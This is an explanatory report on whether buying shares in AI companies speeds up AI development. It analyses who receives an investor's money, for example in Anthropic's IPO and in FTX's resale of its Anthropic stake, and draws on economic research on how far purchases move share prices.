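# Whether buying AI company shares accelerates AI development

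## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) requires a lot of money for chips, data centres, electricity and researchers, and part of that money comes from investors. People who think AI is advancing too fast therefore sometimes hesitate to buy shares in the companies developing or supplying it, such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or Anthropic. Whether buying shares speeds AI up is a question for financial economics more than for ethics. In principle, the answer is the number of extra dollars spent on AI for each dollar that goes into the shares.

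Investors who worry about AI have argued about this for years, often on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *How to make money off of AGI ethically*, a 2023 LessWrong conversation among Will Eden, Zvi Mowshowitz, Noah Kreutter and Oliver Habryka, includes a blunt statement of the view that buying shares in big public companies makes little difference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) One participant had ethical concerns about investing in private labs such as OpenAI, where an investor might affect how cheaply the company can raise funds, but argued that Microsoft and Google "already have infinite war chests" and will spend the same on AI whoever buys their shares. Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry, will in this view build as much as its capacity allows, and isn't limited by money.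 Zvi Mowshowitz gives similar advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He would avoid any AI company that could plausibly be short of funds, but makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, though not Facebook, because their funding depends little, if at all, on their share price.

The opposing camp argues that a higher share price lets a company raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake. Raising $1 billion takes ten million new shares at $100 each, but only about 9.1 million at $110. The company can also buy more with its shares when it acquires other companies, and it can pay engineers in shares to save cash. Borrowing gets easier too, because lenders are paid before shareholders, so their loans are safer when the shares are worth more. The war-chest side replies that the biggest companies can already afford whatever salaries they like.

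Part of this argument depends on when it is made. In *Should we buy Google stock*, an earlier LessWrong thread, one commenter feared that buying shares would make capital cheaper for companies building AGI, and another answered that Google had apparently not raised any since it first sold shares to the public. That reply is out of date. Even Google now borrows to build data centres, and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, raised $75 billion from new shareholders in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Raising money doesn't prove that a company would have built less without it.

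### Who asks, and why

Many of the people with most at stake got their shares by working at an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the offering price. The value of these pledges depends on the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, so a charity hoping for some of the money has a financial interest in Anthropic's shares before it owns any.

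Other donors buy AI shares on purpose. Some expect high returns and plan to give the gains away. Others want a hedge, meaning an asset that pays off when things go badly for them. One commenter in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity can sensibly own shares in a company it opposes, because if the company succeeds, the charity has more to spend when its work is more urgent. Both plans look worse if buying the shares brings the feared outcome closer. A donor needs to know the size of that effect before she can weigh it against what her gains would pay for.

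Other people are considering divestment, which means selling a company's shares, or refusing to hold them, because of what the company does. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) describes funds with environmental and social criteria that invested heavily in technology companies years ago and must now decide whether to own AI at all. By contrast, three charitable investors, the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million in 2024 because they thought the company's mission fitted their own. The price of those shares has reportedly risen fifty-fold.

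### Shares, and who gets the money

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. If a company has a million equal shares, the holder of one owns a millionth of the company. She is entitled to a millionth of any profit it pays out and, if it closes, a millionth of whatever remains after it settles its debts. The company's market value is the price of one share times the number of shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write, in an essay on how markets would price advanced AI, that share prices reflect the present value of future profits. Investors estimate what the company will earn and discount those earnings, because a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar today.

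Who sells the shares matters a lot to this question. On the primary market, a company sells newly created shares and receives the buyer's money. On the secondary market, one investor sells existing shares to another, and the company receives nothing. Nearly all trading on a stock exchange on an ordinary day is secondary.

In Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, both the company and existing shareholders sold shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all. Roughly $91.6 billion went to Anthropic, and the other $1.9 billion or so went to the existing shareholders. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Someone who bought at that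 price paid about $14 a share more than the IPO buyers had, and Anthropic received none of the roughly $97.

Private companies, whose shares don't trade on an exchange, also have primary and secondary sales. A funding round is a primary sale because the company sells new shares to chosen investors at an agreed valuation. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which employees or early investors sell shares they already own, so it is secondary, though headlines about the two can look similar.

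A company can also return money to investors through a buyback, in which it uses its cash to buy its own shares, usually on the open market, and then cancels them. Investors who sell receive the cash, and those who stay own a larger fraction of a company with less cash. A company that does this on a large scale has more money than it wants to put into projects at that moment. This is weaker evidence for the war-chest view than it seems, and explaining why requires one more idea.

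### The return a project has to beat

The cost of capital is the yearly return investors require for funding a company. It depends mostly on how risky the company is and what they could earn elsewhere. A new project is worth doing only if it returns more than the cost of capital. Otherwise the company would serve its owners better by giving them the money to invest somewhere else.

The standard test of whether a company should fund a project is net present value, which is what the project will pay, converted into today's money at the cost of capital (the return investors demand), minus what it costs today. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a small data centre now and will get $108 million back in a year, with nothing afterwards. If its cost of capital is 7%, the payoff is worth 108 ÷ 1.07, or about $100.9 million today. Net present value is plus $0.9 million, so the company should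 build. If investors demand 9% instead, the same payoff is worth 108 ÷ 1.09, or about $99.1 million, so the company should not build.

A share price can matter even to a company that sells no shares. When the price rises and expected profits stay the same, each new buyer gets less expected profit per dollar, so investors are accepting a lower return. This means the company's cost of capital has fallen, and some projects whose expected returns were too low to justify funding will now be worth funding.

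These changes can be tiny. Economists measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and one estimate is that existing divestment changes a company's cost of capital by 0.44 of a basis point. Lowering the 9% in the example by that much would improve the data centre's net present value by about $4,000, but it needed to improve by more than $900,000. Such a small change would only cause a project to go ahead if the project was already very close to breaking even, though a company with thousands of possible projects may well have a few like that.

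A company with spare cash can always return it to shareholders, so it has to compare any new project with a buyback. Say it expects to earn $8 a year per share indefinitely and its shares cost $100. Buying back a share then earns the remaining owners 8%, which is better than an equally risky project that returns 7.5%. If outside demand alone pushes the share price to $110, the buyback earns only about 7.3%, and the project becomes the better choice. The company has received no new money, yet it has a reason to build more. The textbook answer to the war-chest argument is therefore that share price can affect spending even when a company has plenty of cash. Theory can't settle whether managers at Google or Microsoft actually behave this way. They may set AI budgets according to what rivals are doing or how many chips they can get, and give little thought to the share price.

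### The estimate

These pieces fit into one formula for what a purchase adds to spending on AI:

Extra AI spending = D × a × [f(1 − r) + M × k]

- D is the size of the purchase in dollars.
- The AI share, a, is the fraction of the company's extra spending that goes into AI development, including computing.
- The share paid to the company, f, is the fraction of the purchase that reaches the company.
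- The replacement rate, r, is the fraction of that money which other investors would have supplied if this buyer had not (it has nothing to do with interest rates, for which economists often use the same letter).
- The price multiplier, M, is the lasting rise in the company's market value, in dollars, for each dollar the buyer spends.
- The investment response, k, is the number of extra dollars the company invests for each dollar added to its market value.

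The term f(1 − r) is the direct path. It gives the additional money per dollar, meaning money the company would not have had without this investor, and it assumes the company spends what it gets. The term M × k is the price path, in which the purchase raises the share price and the higher price leads the company to invest more. An ordinary trade on an exchange can work only through the price path, because the company receives none of the money. A purchase of new shares can work through both.

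Separating M from k helps to show what people disagree about, because they often don't address each other's arguments. The war-chest view is a claim about k, that some companies don't respond to their share price. Another sceptic, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread, disputes M instead. He argues that large funds buy a share when it trades below their target price and sell when it trades above, with so much money between them that a small buyer can't move the price. Someone else in the thread replies that buying does raise the price of a company's shares and bonds slightly, in expectation. Because M and k are multiplied, buying shares has no effect through the price if either is zero, so a sceptic needs to be right about only one of them. A long list of useful things a company can do with a high share price therefore proves little by itself, since it supports a larger k but is not evidence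 about M.

A third commenter there thinks venture capital, the early funding of young private companies, differs because it could increase the total that a company raises. That claim depends on both f and r. If five other funds were ready to make the same investment, the buyer would add nothing, even though f may be at its maximum.

This section treats the question as causal, so a buyer's effect is the difference between what happens with the purchase and what would have happened without it. What happens after the purchase is a poor guide to that difference. An AI company may announce a bigger data-centre budget a month after somebody buys its shares, but good sales figures, rather than the purchase, could easily have caused both the bigger budget and a rise in the share price. The buyer's effect also depends on what she would otherwise have done with her money. If she would have put it in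 a fund that tracks the whole American stock market, a good part of it would have gone into the same few technology companies anyway, so her effect is smaller than the full purchase suggests.

The same comparison applies to people who already own shares. A founder or donor deciding whether to keep her shares is comparing what happens if she sells with what happens if she doesn't. How she acquired the shares doesn't change the effect of selling them. If she sells on an exchange, the same formula applies with D negative.

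The formula gives an effect per dollar, which to a first approximation is the same for every investor. In the 2023 conversation, one participant says that a billionaire should think about the social effects of AI investments, because buying a share lowers the company's cost of capital, while a 28-year-old tech worker can do little harm and should look after himself. The participant is surely right that the tech worker has a smaller total effect, because he invests less, but what he stands to gain, or to give away later, is smaller in the same proportion. So if investing a billion dollars is a bad trade-off, investing ten thousand probably is too.

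## Finding out who receives the money

The easiest number in the formula to determine is f, because it depends mostly on whether the sale was primary or secondary, which is usually documented. When the company and existing holders sell in the same offering, f is what the company keeps after fees, divided by what all the buyers paid. A buyer who invests through a fund has to find out who sold the fund its shares.

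| Purchase | Who gets the cash | f |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade on an exchange | The investor who sells | 0 |
| Index fund | Almost entirely investors who sell to the fund | About 0 |
| Initial public offering, at the offer price | The company and any existing holders who sell | 0 to nearly 1, depending on the split |
| New shares from a company already listed | The company | Close to 1 |
| Private funding round | The company | Close to 1 |
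| Convertible note bought from the company | The company, on the day it borrows | Close to 1 |
| Tender offer | Employees and early investors | 0 |
| Resale of private shares | The previous holder | 0 |
| Fund or special vehicle holding private shares | Depends on where the vehicle gets its shares | 0 to nearly 1 |

### Shares on an exchange

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, mostly from other investors on the exchange, so f is about 0, as it is for someone who buys the shares there herself. It rises slightly when a company on the list issues new shares and the fund buys some of them directly from the company. D, the size of the purchase, includes only the part of the buyer's money that goes into the AI company's shares. If a fund keeps 5% of its assets in Nvidia, $1,000 in the fund buys $50 of Nvidia, so D is $50.

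When a listed company needs more money, it usually sells a block of new shares through banks at a set price, and f is close to 1. News stories sometimes call this a "secondary offering", but they use the same phrase when a large shareholder sells and the company gets nothing. A company can also sell new shares a few at a time in ordinary exchange trading, which is called an at-the-market offering. A buyer then can't tell whether her shares came from the company, but she can estimate f by dividing the number of shares the company sold by the total number traded over the same period. If the company sold one million of the 200 million shares traded, f is 0.005.

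### Reading a prospectus

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it publishes a prospectus, a document that sets out the business and the terms of the sale. A draft appears first, inside a filing called Form S-1. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a small table with four lines:

- the offering price
- the underwriting discount, which is the fee for the banks that run the sale
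- the proceeds to Anthropic, before expenses
- the proceeds to selling stockholders, before expenses, meaning existing owners who sell alongside the company

The amounts are blank in the draft because Anthropic had not yet set a price. The final prospectus fills them in.

The value of f is the total proceeds to the company divided by the total offering price. If buyers pay $1 billion, the banks keep $30 million, the company gets $776 million and existing holders get $194 million, then f is 0.776. Lawyers' bills and other expenses lower it a little further. In Anthropic's IPO f was about 0.98, but it can be different for other companies. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* describes the decision to include existing holders as a break with SpaceX's approach.

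Two other parts of the prospectus can change the answer. Banks often have an option to buy extra shares at the offer price, and the cover lists who supplies them. Anthropic supplied all of its extra shares, so f went up very slightly when the banks used the option. If existing holders had supplied them, f would have gone down. The prospectus also describes how the company plans to use the money. A company that sells new shares and immediately uses the cash to buy out an early investor has an f of nearly 1 based on the cover, but it has no extra money to spend. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to use its proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure.

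When people buy shares in an IPO, the company receives money, though some buyers think it doesn't because they order the shares through the same brokerage account as any others. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves. At $83 a share, that comes to up to $16 billion, excluding the banks' extra shares. Each dollar these investors spent in the IPO funded Anthropic as directly as a dollar from a pension fund.

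Others make the reverse mistake of counting a purchase on the first day of trading as funding, although the seller is an existing shareholder, such as an IPO buyer taking a quick profit. A buyer can't always tell from the price which kind of purchase she made, because Anthropic's shares traded back near $83 on their second day. She needs to know whether her broker gave her shares from the offering or bought them in the market.

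### Shares in private companies

Private companies rarely publish a prospectus, so the buyer has to check who is selling the shares. In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing both a funding round and a tender offer at a valuation of about $350 billion. The round could raise more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). In the tender offer, current and former staff with at least a year's service could sell $5–6 billion of shares to outside investors rather than to Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. An investor could therefore get a similar stake at a similar price through either one, with f close to 1 in the round and 0 in the tender offer.

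A private placement is a sale to a few chosen buyers without a public offering. Anthropic closed a $26 billion placement alongside its IPO, selling shares to seven companies including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The shares were new, not resold as the term "private placement" might suggest, so f was close to 1.

A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, often at a funding round or an IPO. The company gets the money when it borrows and no more when the loan converts. Part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic comes from notes that converted at the IPO, but Amazon bought no new shares in the private placement. Notes can also produce a loss in a company's accounts without the company spending any money. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that an $80 billion "loss" came from Anthropic's rising share price, which made the shares it owed its noteholders more valuable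 and so increased the debt in its accounts.

### One stake, sold twice

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Earlier that year, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into an Anthropic funding round, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). Anthropic received that money, so f was close to 1.

The managers who took over the bankrupt group had to sell its assets to pay its creditors. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024) records that on 2 February 2024 they asked the bankruptcy court to approve a procedure for selling the Anthropic shares, and that the court agreed three weeks later. In March they arranged to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, from Abu Dhabi, which bought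 $500 million worth, and the trading firm Jane Street bought $100 million worth, according to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*.

A court filing of 31 May covered the rest of the stake, which went for $452.2 million, as BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) reports. This was about 15 million shares, again at $30, and a venture capital fund called G Squared bought 4.5 million of them, according to Bitcoinist. (The $30 isn't comparable with the $83 IPO price. FTX's 44.5 million shares were about 8% of the company, which implies roughly 560 million in all, and the IPO alone sold twice that many. Anthropic has evidently split its shares since.)

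The buyers in 2024 paid about $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid for the same shares. None of that money went to Anthropic, so f was 0. Some creditors argued over who among them should benefit, but the outcome did not affect f.

Unchained's account of the March sale lists the Ford Foundation among the buyers. Ford was one of three charitable investors that bought Anthropic shares because they liked the company's mission. All three paid $30 a share, so the other two probably bought from FTX too. If so, the money from all three helped to repay the customers of a failed crypto exchange, and none of it went to Anthropic.

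FTX's managers also sold a convertible note issued by Dave, a banking-app company, for which the group had paid $100 million in 2022. Dave itself bought the note for $71 million and agreed to pay up to $29 million more later in certain circumstances. Divestment takes cash out of a company when the investor sells to the company, but not when the investor sells to another investor. In the formula, D is negative in both cases, but f is 1 when the company is the buyer and 0 when another investor is.

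### How resales can still help a company

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and staff value those shares less if they can't sell them. People Matters, a trade publication for personnel managers, describes equity as central to recruiting and keeping AI staff, and share sales as a way to reward early employees while the company stays private. This is plausible, but it is the publication's opinion, and good measurements of how many people a tender offer attracts or keeps are hard to find. Share sales could also lead staff to leave, because an employee who has just sold $5 million of shares can afford to quit.

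There is some evidence that companies see resales as competition for their own fundraising. RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* claims that Anthropic limited sales by its staff because they could lower the share price in its next funding round. According to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, FTX's managers planned to sell only after Anthropic's "capital raising efforts". If investors have a limited amount to spend on one company, those who buy from employees in a tender offer instead of joining a funding round could leave the company with less money.

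The argument about early investors is that venture funds will back a company more readily if they expect to be able to sell later, and that selling gives them cash for the next start-up. Anthropic's backers don't seem to have been desperate to sell. *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*, in The Information, describes venture firms holding on after the IPO, when at least four of them were in line to make ten times their money. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic had been considering longer-than-usual lockups, periods after an IPO when existing holders can't sell, so some of the firms may have been unable to sell. Anthropic's shares were also in heavy demand, and investors in a struggling start-up might care much more about being able to sell.

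None of this changes f, which stays at 0 for a resale. If resales help the company, that effect belongs in the price path, M × k. One more buyer adds to it only if sellers would otherwise have found it harder to sell or got a lower price. The effect also depends on who is selling. FTX's creditors were neither Anthropic engineers nor likely investors in its next round, so paying them did little for the company even by this route.

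### Buyers who may not own the shares

Many people who wanted to invest in Anthropic before its IPO used a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools money from several investors to make a single investment. If an SPV buys new shares from the company, f is close to 1, reduced by the manager's fees. If it buys from an employee, f is 0. Some SPVs hold no shares, only a contract with a shareholder, and the contract's value follows the share price. Some funds that hold private shares trade on an exchange. Someone who buys into one of these funds on the exchange usually pays a previous investor in the fund, so even the fund receives nothing.

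Anthropic (2026) warned about these arrangements in a notice it first published in February. Its bylaws void any sale of its shares that its board has not approved, and the company won't recognise the buyer as a shareholder. It bars SPVs from acquiring its shares at all. It also warns that forward contracts, which promise shares later, and digital tokens that supposedly represent shares may be worthless.

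In May 2026 Anthropic added to its notice the names of eight firms it described as unauthorised, including Forge Global and Hiive, two well-known marketplaces for private shares. Both replied that they handle only transfers the issuing company has approved, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. A later version of the notice lists only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, and states that removing a name does not mean approval.

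A buyer in a void sale has paid someone, but Anthropic's books still list the old owner. The buyer may have a claim against the seller or the SPV, but Anthropic doesn't have to honour it. The law is less clear-cut than the notice suggests. Axios notes that under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company needs a shareholder's agreement to restrict shares they already hold. Companies also find it nearly impossible to police private contracts between an approved shareholder and an SPV, and Axios expected Anthropic to do little enforcement with an IPO ahead.

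Whether a resale is valid or void doesn't affect the estimate, because Anthropic receives nothing either way. A buyer is most likely to get f wrong if she joined an SPV that claimed to be investing in a funding round, because she may think she funded the company when her money went to an existing shareholder. To use an f close to 1, she would need evidence that the company sold new shares to the SPV, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

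## Estimating how far a purchase moves the share price

An ordinary trade on an exchange can affect a company only through its share price. That effect depends first on M, the lasting rise in the company's market value per dollar spent on its shares. If M is 1, buying 1% of the shares raises the price by 1%. Many economists report the inverse of M, the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which other investors cut their holdings when the price rises by 1%. If they sell readily, the elasticity is high and M is close to zero.

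### The case for zero

Standard theory supports the sceptic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread, who thinks that large funds' target prices stop small buyers from moving a share's price. A purchase by someone who knows nothing new doesn't change what the company will earn, so investors who see the price rise can sell and buy something similar that is now better value. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2026) cites a version of the textbook model in which the elasticity for a single company's shares is above 5,000. M would then be below 0.0002, so a $1 billion purchase would add less than $200,000 to the company's value.

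The argument is weaker if funds disagree about what a share is worth. Suppose one fund's target price is $100 and another's is $101. The first fund sells at just over $100, but once it has no shares left, the next buyer has to pay just over $101. The first fund could borrow shares and sell those, but this is risky, and many funds' rules forbid it. So even if every fund has a target price, a large enough purchase can still raise the market price.

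Index funds, which buy at any price, may have made the market less elastic. The sceptic accepts this but points out that it took tens of trillions of dollars, far more than any charity has. A charity doesn't need to change the elasticity itself, because it would be buying shares in a market where other investors have already done so.

### What happens when a company joins an index

Economists test the theory by studying large purchases unrelated to a company's prospects. They often use additions to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, because funds that track the index have to buy a new member's shares whatever they think of the company. Shleifer (1986), in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?*, studied companies that joined after September 1976 and found that their shares gained about 3% more than the market around the announcement. The gain lasted at least ten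 days and was larger when index funds bought more. It was unrelated to S&P's bond ratings, which Shleifer took as evidence that investors weren't treating membership as a sign of quality. His results imply an M of about 1.

In the same year, Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel also found a gain of about 3%, but in their data the price fell back within two weeks. The lasting M would then be close to zero. Researchers also disputed whether joining an index conveys news about the company. Kaul, Mehrotra and Morck point out in *Demand Curves for Stocks Do Slope Down* (2000) that investors might see membership as a good sign for the company, or expect its shares to become easier to trade. Either could raise the price even without index funds' purchases.

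The gain from joining the index later grew, and then almost disappeared. Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, report an average gain of 7.4% in the 1990s but less than 1% between 2010 and 2020, although index funds were buying a much larger part of each company by then. In a 2024 draft, they estimate M by dividing the average gain by the average net purchase. Between 2010 and 2020, 63% of new members moved up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies. Funds tracking that index had to sell while S&P 500 funds bought, so net purchases came to only 0.3% of the company. For the other 37% of new members, net purchases came to 5.6%. The average across all new members was about 2.3%. Dividing the average gain of 0.8% by this gives an M of 0.37 (using unrounded figures), compared with 6.75 in the late 1990s.

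The 0.37 may be too low, because traders now try to guess which company S&P will choose and buy its shares early. When Greenwood and Sammon include the 20 trading days before the announcement, the recent estimate of M rises from 0.37 to 1.3. That is still far below the estimate for the earlier period, which is 9.1 by the same measure.

The 0.37 is also an average of two very different groups. Companies that moved up from the mid-sized index lost 1.8% relative to the market, even though index funds bought slightly more of their shares than they sold. The other new members gained 5.4%, and dividing that by 5.6% gives an M of nearly 1. This group includes Tesla, which gained 53% in 2020, but leaving Tesla out only lowers M to about 0.8. Tesla is the closest these data come to testing a giant technology company, but it isn't a good test because the index change came 32 days after the announcement,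 compared with the usual gap of under ten, so other good news may explain part of the gain.

Greenwood and Sammon think M fell mostly because other professional investors learned to sell to the index funds. These investors know roughly when the funds will buy and that the funds have no inside information. If a donor buys shares without advance notice, the recent index figures could understate M for her purchase.

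### Estimates for one company

In 2019, Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo used the reports that large American institutions have to file on the shares they own to estimate how each institution's holdings depend on a company's market value and other characteristics. This is difficult because prices and demand affect each other. An institution may own a lot of an expensive share because its own purchases, and those of investors with similar opinions, raised the price.

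To get around this, Koijen and Yogo used only the part of the price that comes from how many other institutions can hold the share under their own rules, and how much money those institutions have. That part shouldn't depend on any one institution's opinion of the company. Once the model has an elasticity for every institution, it can predict how far the price must rise before the others will sell enough shares to a new buyer. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) summarises the finding that institutions respond to prices far less than efficient-market theory assumes.

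Other methods also give values well above zero. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, list single-company estimates of 0.7 to 2.5 from index changes and 0.8 from investors reinvesting their dividends, and conclude that M is around 1. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reaches a similar figure from a model of how orders arrive in the market, in which M is higher for volatile shares and lower for heavily traded ones. Nvidia's shares are both volatile and heavily traded, so the model doesn't settle whether their M should be above or below average. Some estimates are lower, including one of 0.3 to 0.5 by Pavlova and Sikorskaya.

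Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that much of this work measures the wrong thing. They imagine the US central bank promising to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. An investor who owns the asset has no reason to sell at the announcement, because her expected return stays the same until the support ends. She would sell heavily just before then, but an economist who looked only at her holdings on the day of the announcement would conclude that she ignores prices. If price changes last two years on average and investors can trade every day, the measured elasticity in their model is 1/730 of the true one. They also find that many elasticities in Koijen and Yogo's model become negative when they remove one of its restrictions, which would mean that those institutions want more of a share when its price rises.

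Chaudhry (2026), in *van Binsbergen David Opp (2026) MFA Discussion*, replies with an example about cereal. If a shop cuts the price by 10% for one day, customers stock up, but if the cut is permanent, they buy only a little more. The right elasticity to use depends on the purpose. A donor who plans to hold her shares for years needs to know how other investors respond to a lasting price change, which is what most of the literature tries to measure. On that basis, Chaudhry estimates that M for one company is about 2.

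The two sides disagree more about why M is high than about its size. Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that permanent purchases could plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more for the market as a whole, even when investors can trade freely. Their criticism is a better reason to doubt that investors are sluggish than to set M at zero. Both sides agree that an elasticity depends on the kind of purchase, so a figure estimated from index changes may not apply to a donor's purchase.

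### Why the whole market moves more

M is larger for the stock market as a whole. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of American shares by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8, compared with 5 to 10 cents in standard models. They call their view the inelastic markets hypothesis.

The difference arises because one company's shares are a fairly close substitute for another's. If Microsoft gets expensive, a fund can sell it and buy Google. But if all shares get expensive, the fund would have to switch to bonds, which its rules may not allow. Hedge funds have more freedom, but they own less than 5% of the market and tend to sell in a crisis.

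A simplified version of Gabaix and Koijen's model shows where the $5 comes from. In this version, a single fund owns every share and must keep 80% of its assets in shares. It has $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. An investor then moves $1.25 from bonds into the fund, intending 80% of it, or $1, to go into shares. The fund has no more shares to buy, so it ends up with $21.25 of bonds, and its shares must be worth $85 to make up 80% of the total. The $1 of extra demand has raised the value of the market by $5.

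Gabaix and Koijen estimated the multiplier from real data by measuring how prices changed in quarters when one large group of investors, such as pension funds, bought or sold unusually heavily for reasons that other groups didn't share. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, found that the general method behind this work can't determine the answer in some circumstances. Their own method, applied to data up to the end of 2025, gives a multiplier of 4.46 with twelve groups of investors and 9.42 with only the six largest. The twelve-group version fails a statistical test, probably because some groups respond to prices much more than others. Both figures are far above the standard models' prediction, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat 5 as precise.

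Someone who buys shares in one AI company needs the single-company figure first. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* that comparisons between companies only reveal how one share's price moves relative to similar ones. The resulting figure suits a buyer who sells other shares to pay for her purchase. If she uses cash or sells bonds, she also pushes up the market as a whole. With a market multiplier of 5, the market value of a company that makes up 5% of the market would rise by roughly another 25 cents for each dollar she spends. Buying shares in a supermarket instead would have the same extra effect on the AI company.

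### Money flowing into funds

A fund that specialises in AI buys many similar companies at once, so other investors have fewer close substitutes to switch to. Gabaix and Koijen list three studies that estimate the multiplier for purchases of broad groups of shares, such as those of all small companies, and the estimates are all around 5.

Research on sustainable funds is closer to the question of AI investing, because many of their investors also care about more than returns. Van der Beck (2023), in *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, uses institutions' trades to estimate that each dollar flowing towards the shares favoured by environmental, social and governance (ESG) funds adds about $0.70 to those shares' total value. He calculates that these flows raised returns by about 2 percentage points a year, and that without them ESG funds would not have beaten the market between 2017 and 2022.

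*Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (2021), an early draft, estimates that each dollar of purchases raises the shares' total value by $2 to $2.50. A later draft, van der Beck (2022), puts the rise at $0.40. The drafts don't all define the purchase in quite the same way, but a sixfold range in one author's work on one question suggests that the answer depends heavily on the model.

Fund purchases may also attract more money. Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024) found that when money flows into a fund with few holdings, the fund's purchases push up the price of shares it already owns. This raises the fund's returns, and investors, who can't tell the increase from good stock-picking, put in more money. The same cycle could happen in an AI fund, and it could run in reverse when investors withdraw.

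### Temporary effects and information

Only lasting price effects count towards M. Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford found that when investors pull out of mutual funds, the funds' forced sales push down the prices of shares that many of them own, but the prices later recover. A company is unlikely to change its data centre plans because of a dip like that. A donor's purchase can have a longer effect because she keeps the shares off the market for as long as she holds them. The effect should reverse when she sells, so if she sells after five years, her purchase raises the price for roughly five years.

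Purchases can also move prices because of what other investors infer from them. Traders can't tell whether an unknown buyer has good information, so they may raise their prices in case she does. If she does, the price would have risen anyway when the news came out, and her purchase only makes it rise sooner. If she doesn't, as is usual with a hedge, this part of the effect should fade as the company publishes its results. A famous investor who announces a purchase may have a longer-lasting effect if other people copy her and keep their shares.

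This helps to explain why studies of individual trades give an M of around 15, much higher than other methods give. Institutions usually split a large order into many small ones. Gabaix and Koijen suggest that one small trade often comes with perhaps 14 others like it, and that researchers who look at it alone attribute the whole order's effect to that one trade. If so, an M of 15 would overstate the effect of a donor's single purchase.

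### Choosing a value

| Evidence | What the buyer buys | M |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook model, cited by van Binsbergen and colleagues | One company | Below 0.0002 |
| S&P 500 additions in 2010–2020, Greenwood and Sammon | One company | 0.37, or 1.3 over a longer period |
| Review of earlier studies, Gabaix and Koijen | One company | About 1 |
| Review of earlier studies, Chaudhry | One company | About 2 |
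| Flows into sustainable funds, van der Beck | A group of companies | 0.7 (0.4 to 2.5 in earlier drafts) |
| Purchases by large investor groups, Gabaix and Koijen | The whole market | About 5 |
| Newer version of that method, Hahn and colleagues | The whole market | 4.5 or 9.4 |

An M of 1 is a reasonable central value for someone who buys one large company's shares and holds them for years, and most of the evidence fits a range of about 0.3 to 2. There is little direct evidence on the very largest technology companies, so the true value for Nvidia or Microsoft could be outside that range. Using an M of 0.1 concedes a lot to the sceptic, since it is lower than nearly all the measured values, and using an M of 0 assumes he is completely right.

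Suppose a company has ten billion shares at $400 each, so it is worth $4 trillion. If a foundation spends $1 billion on existing shares, it buys 0.025% of the company.

| M | Rise in market value | Rise in price | Rise per $400 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1 | $100 million | 0.0025% | 1 cent |
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.025% | 10 cents |

Even the largest of these effects would be invisible on a price chart, because a share like this can easily move several dollars in a day.

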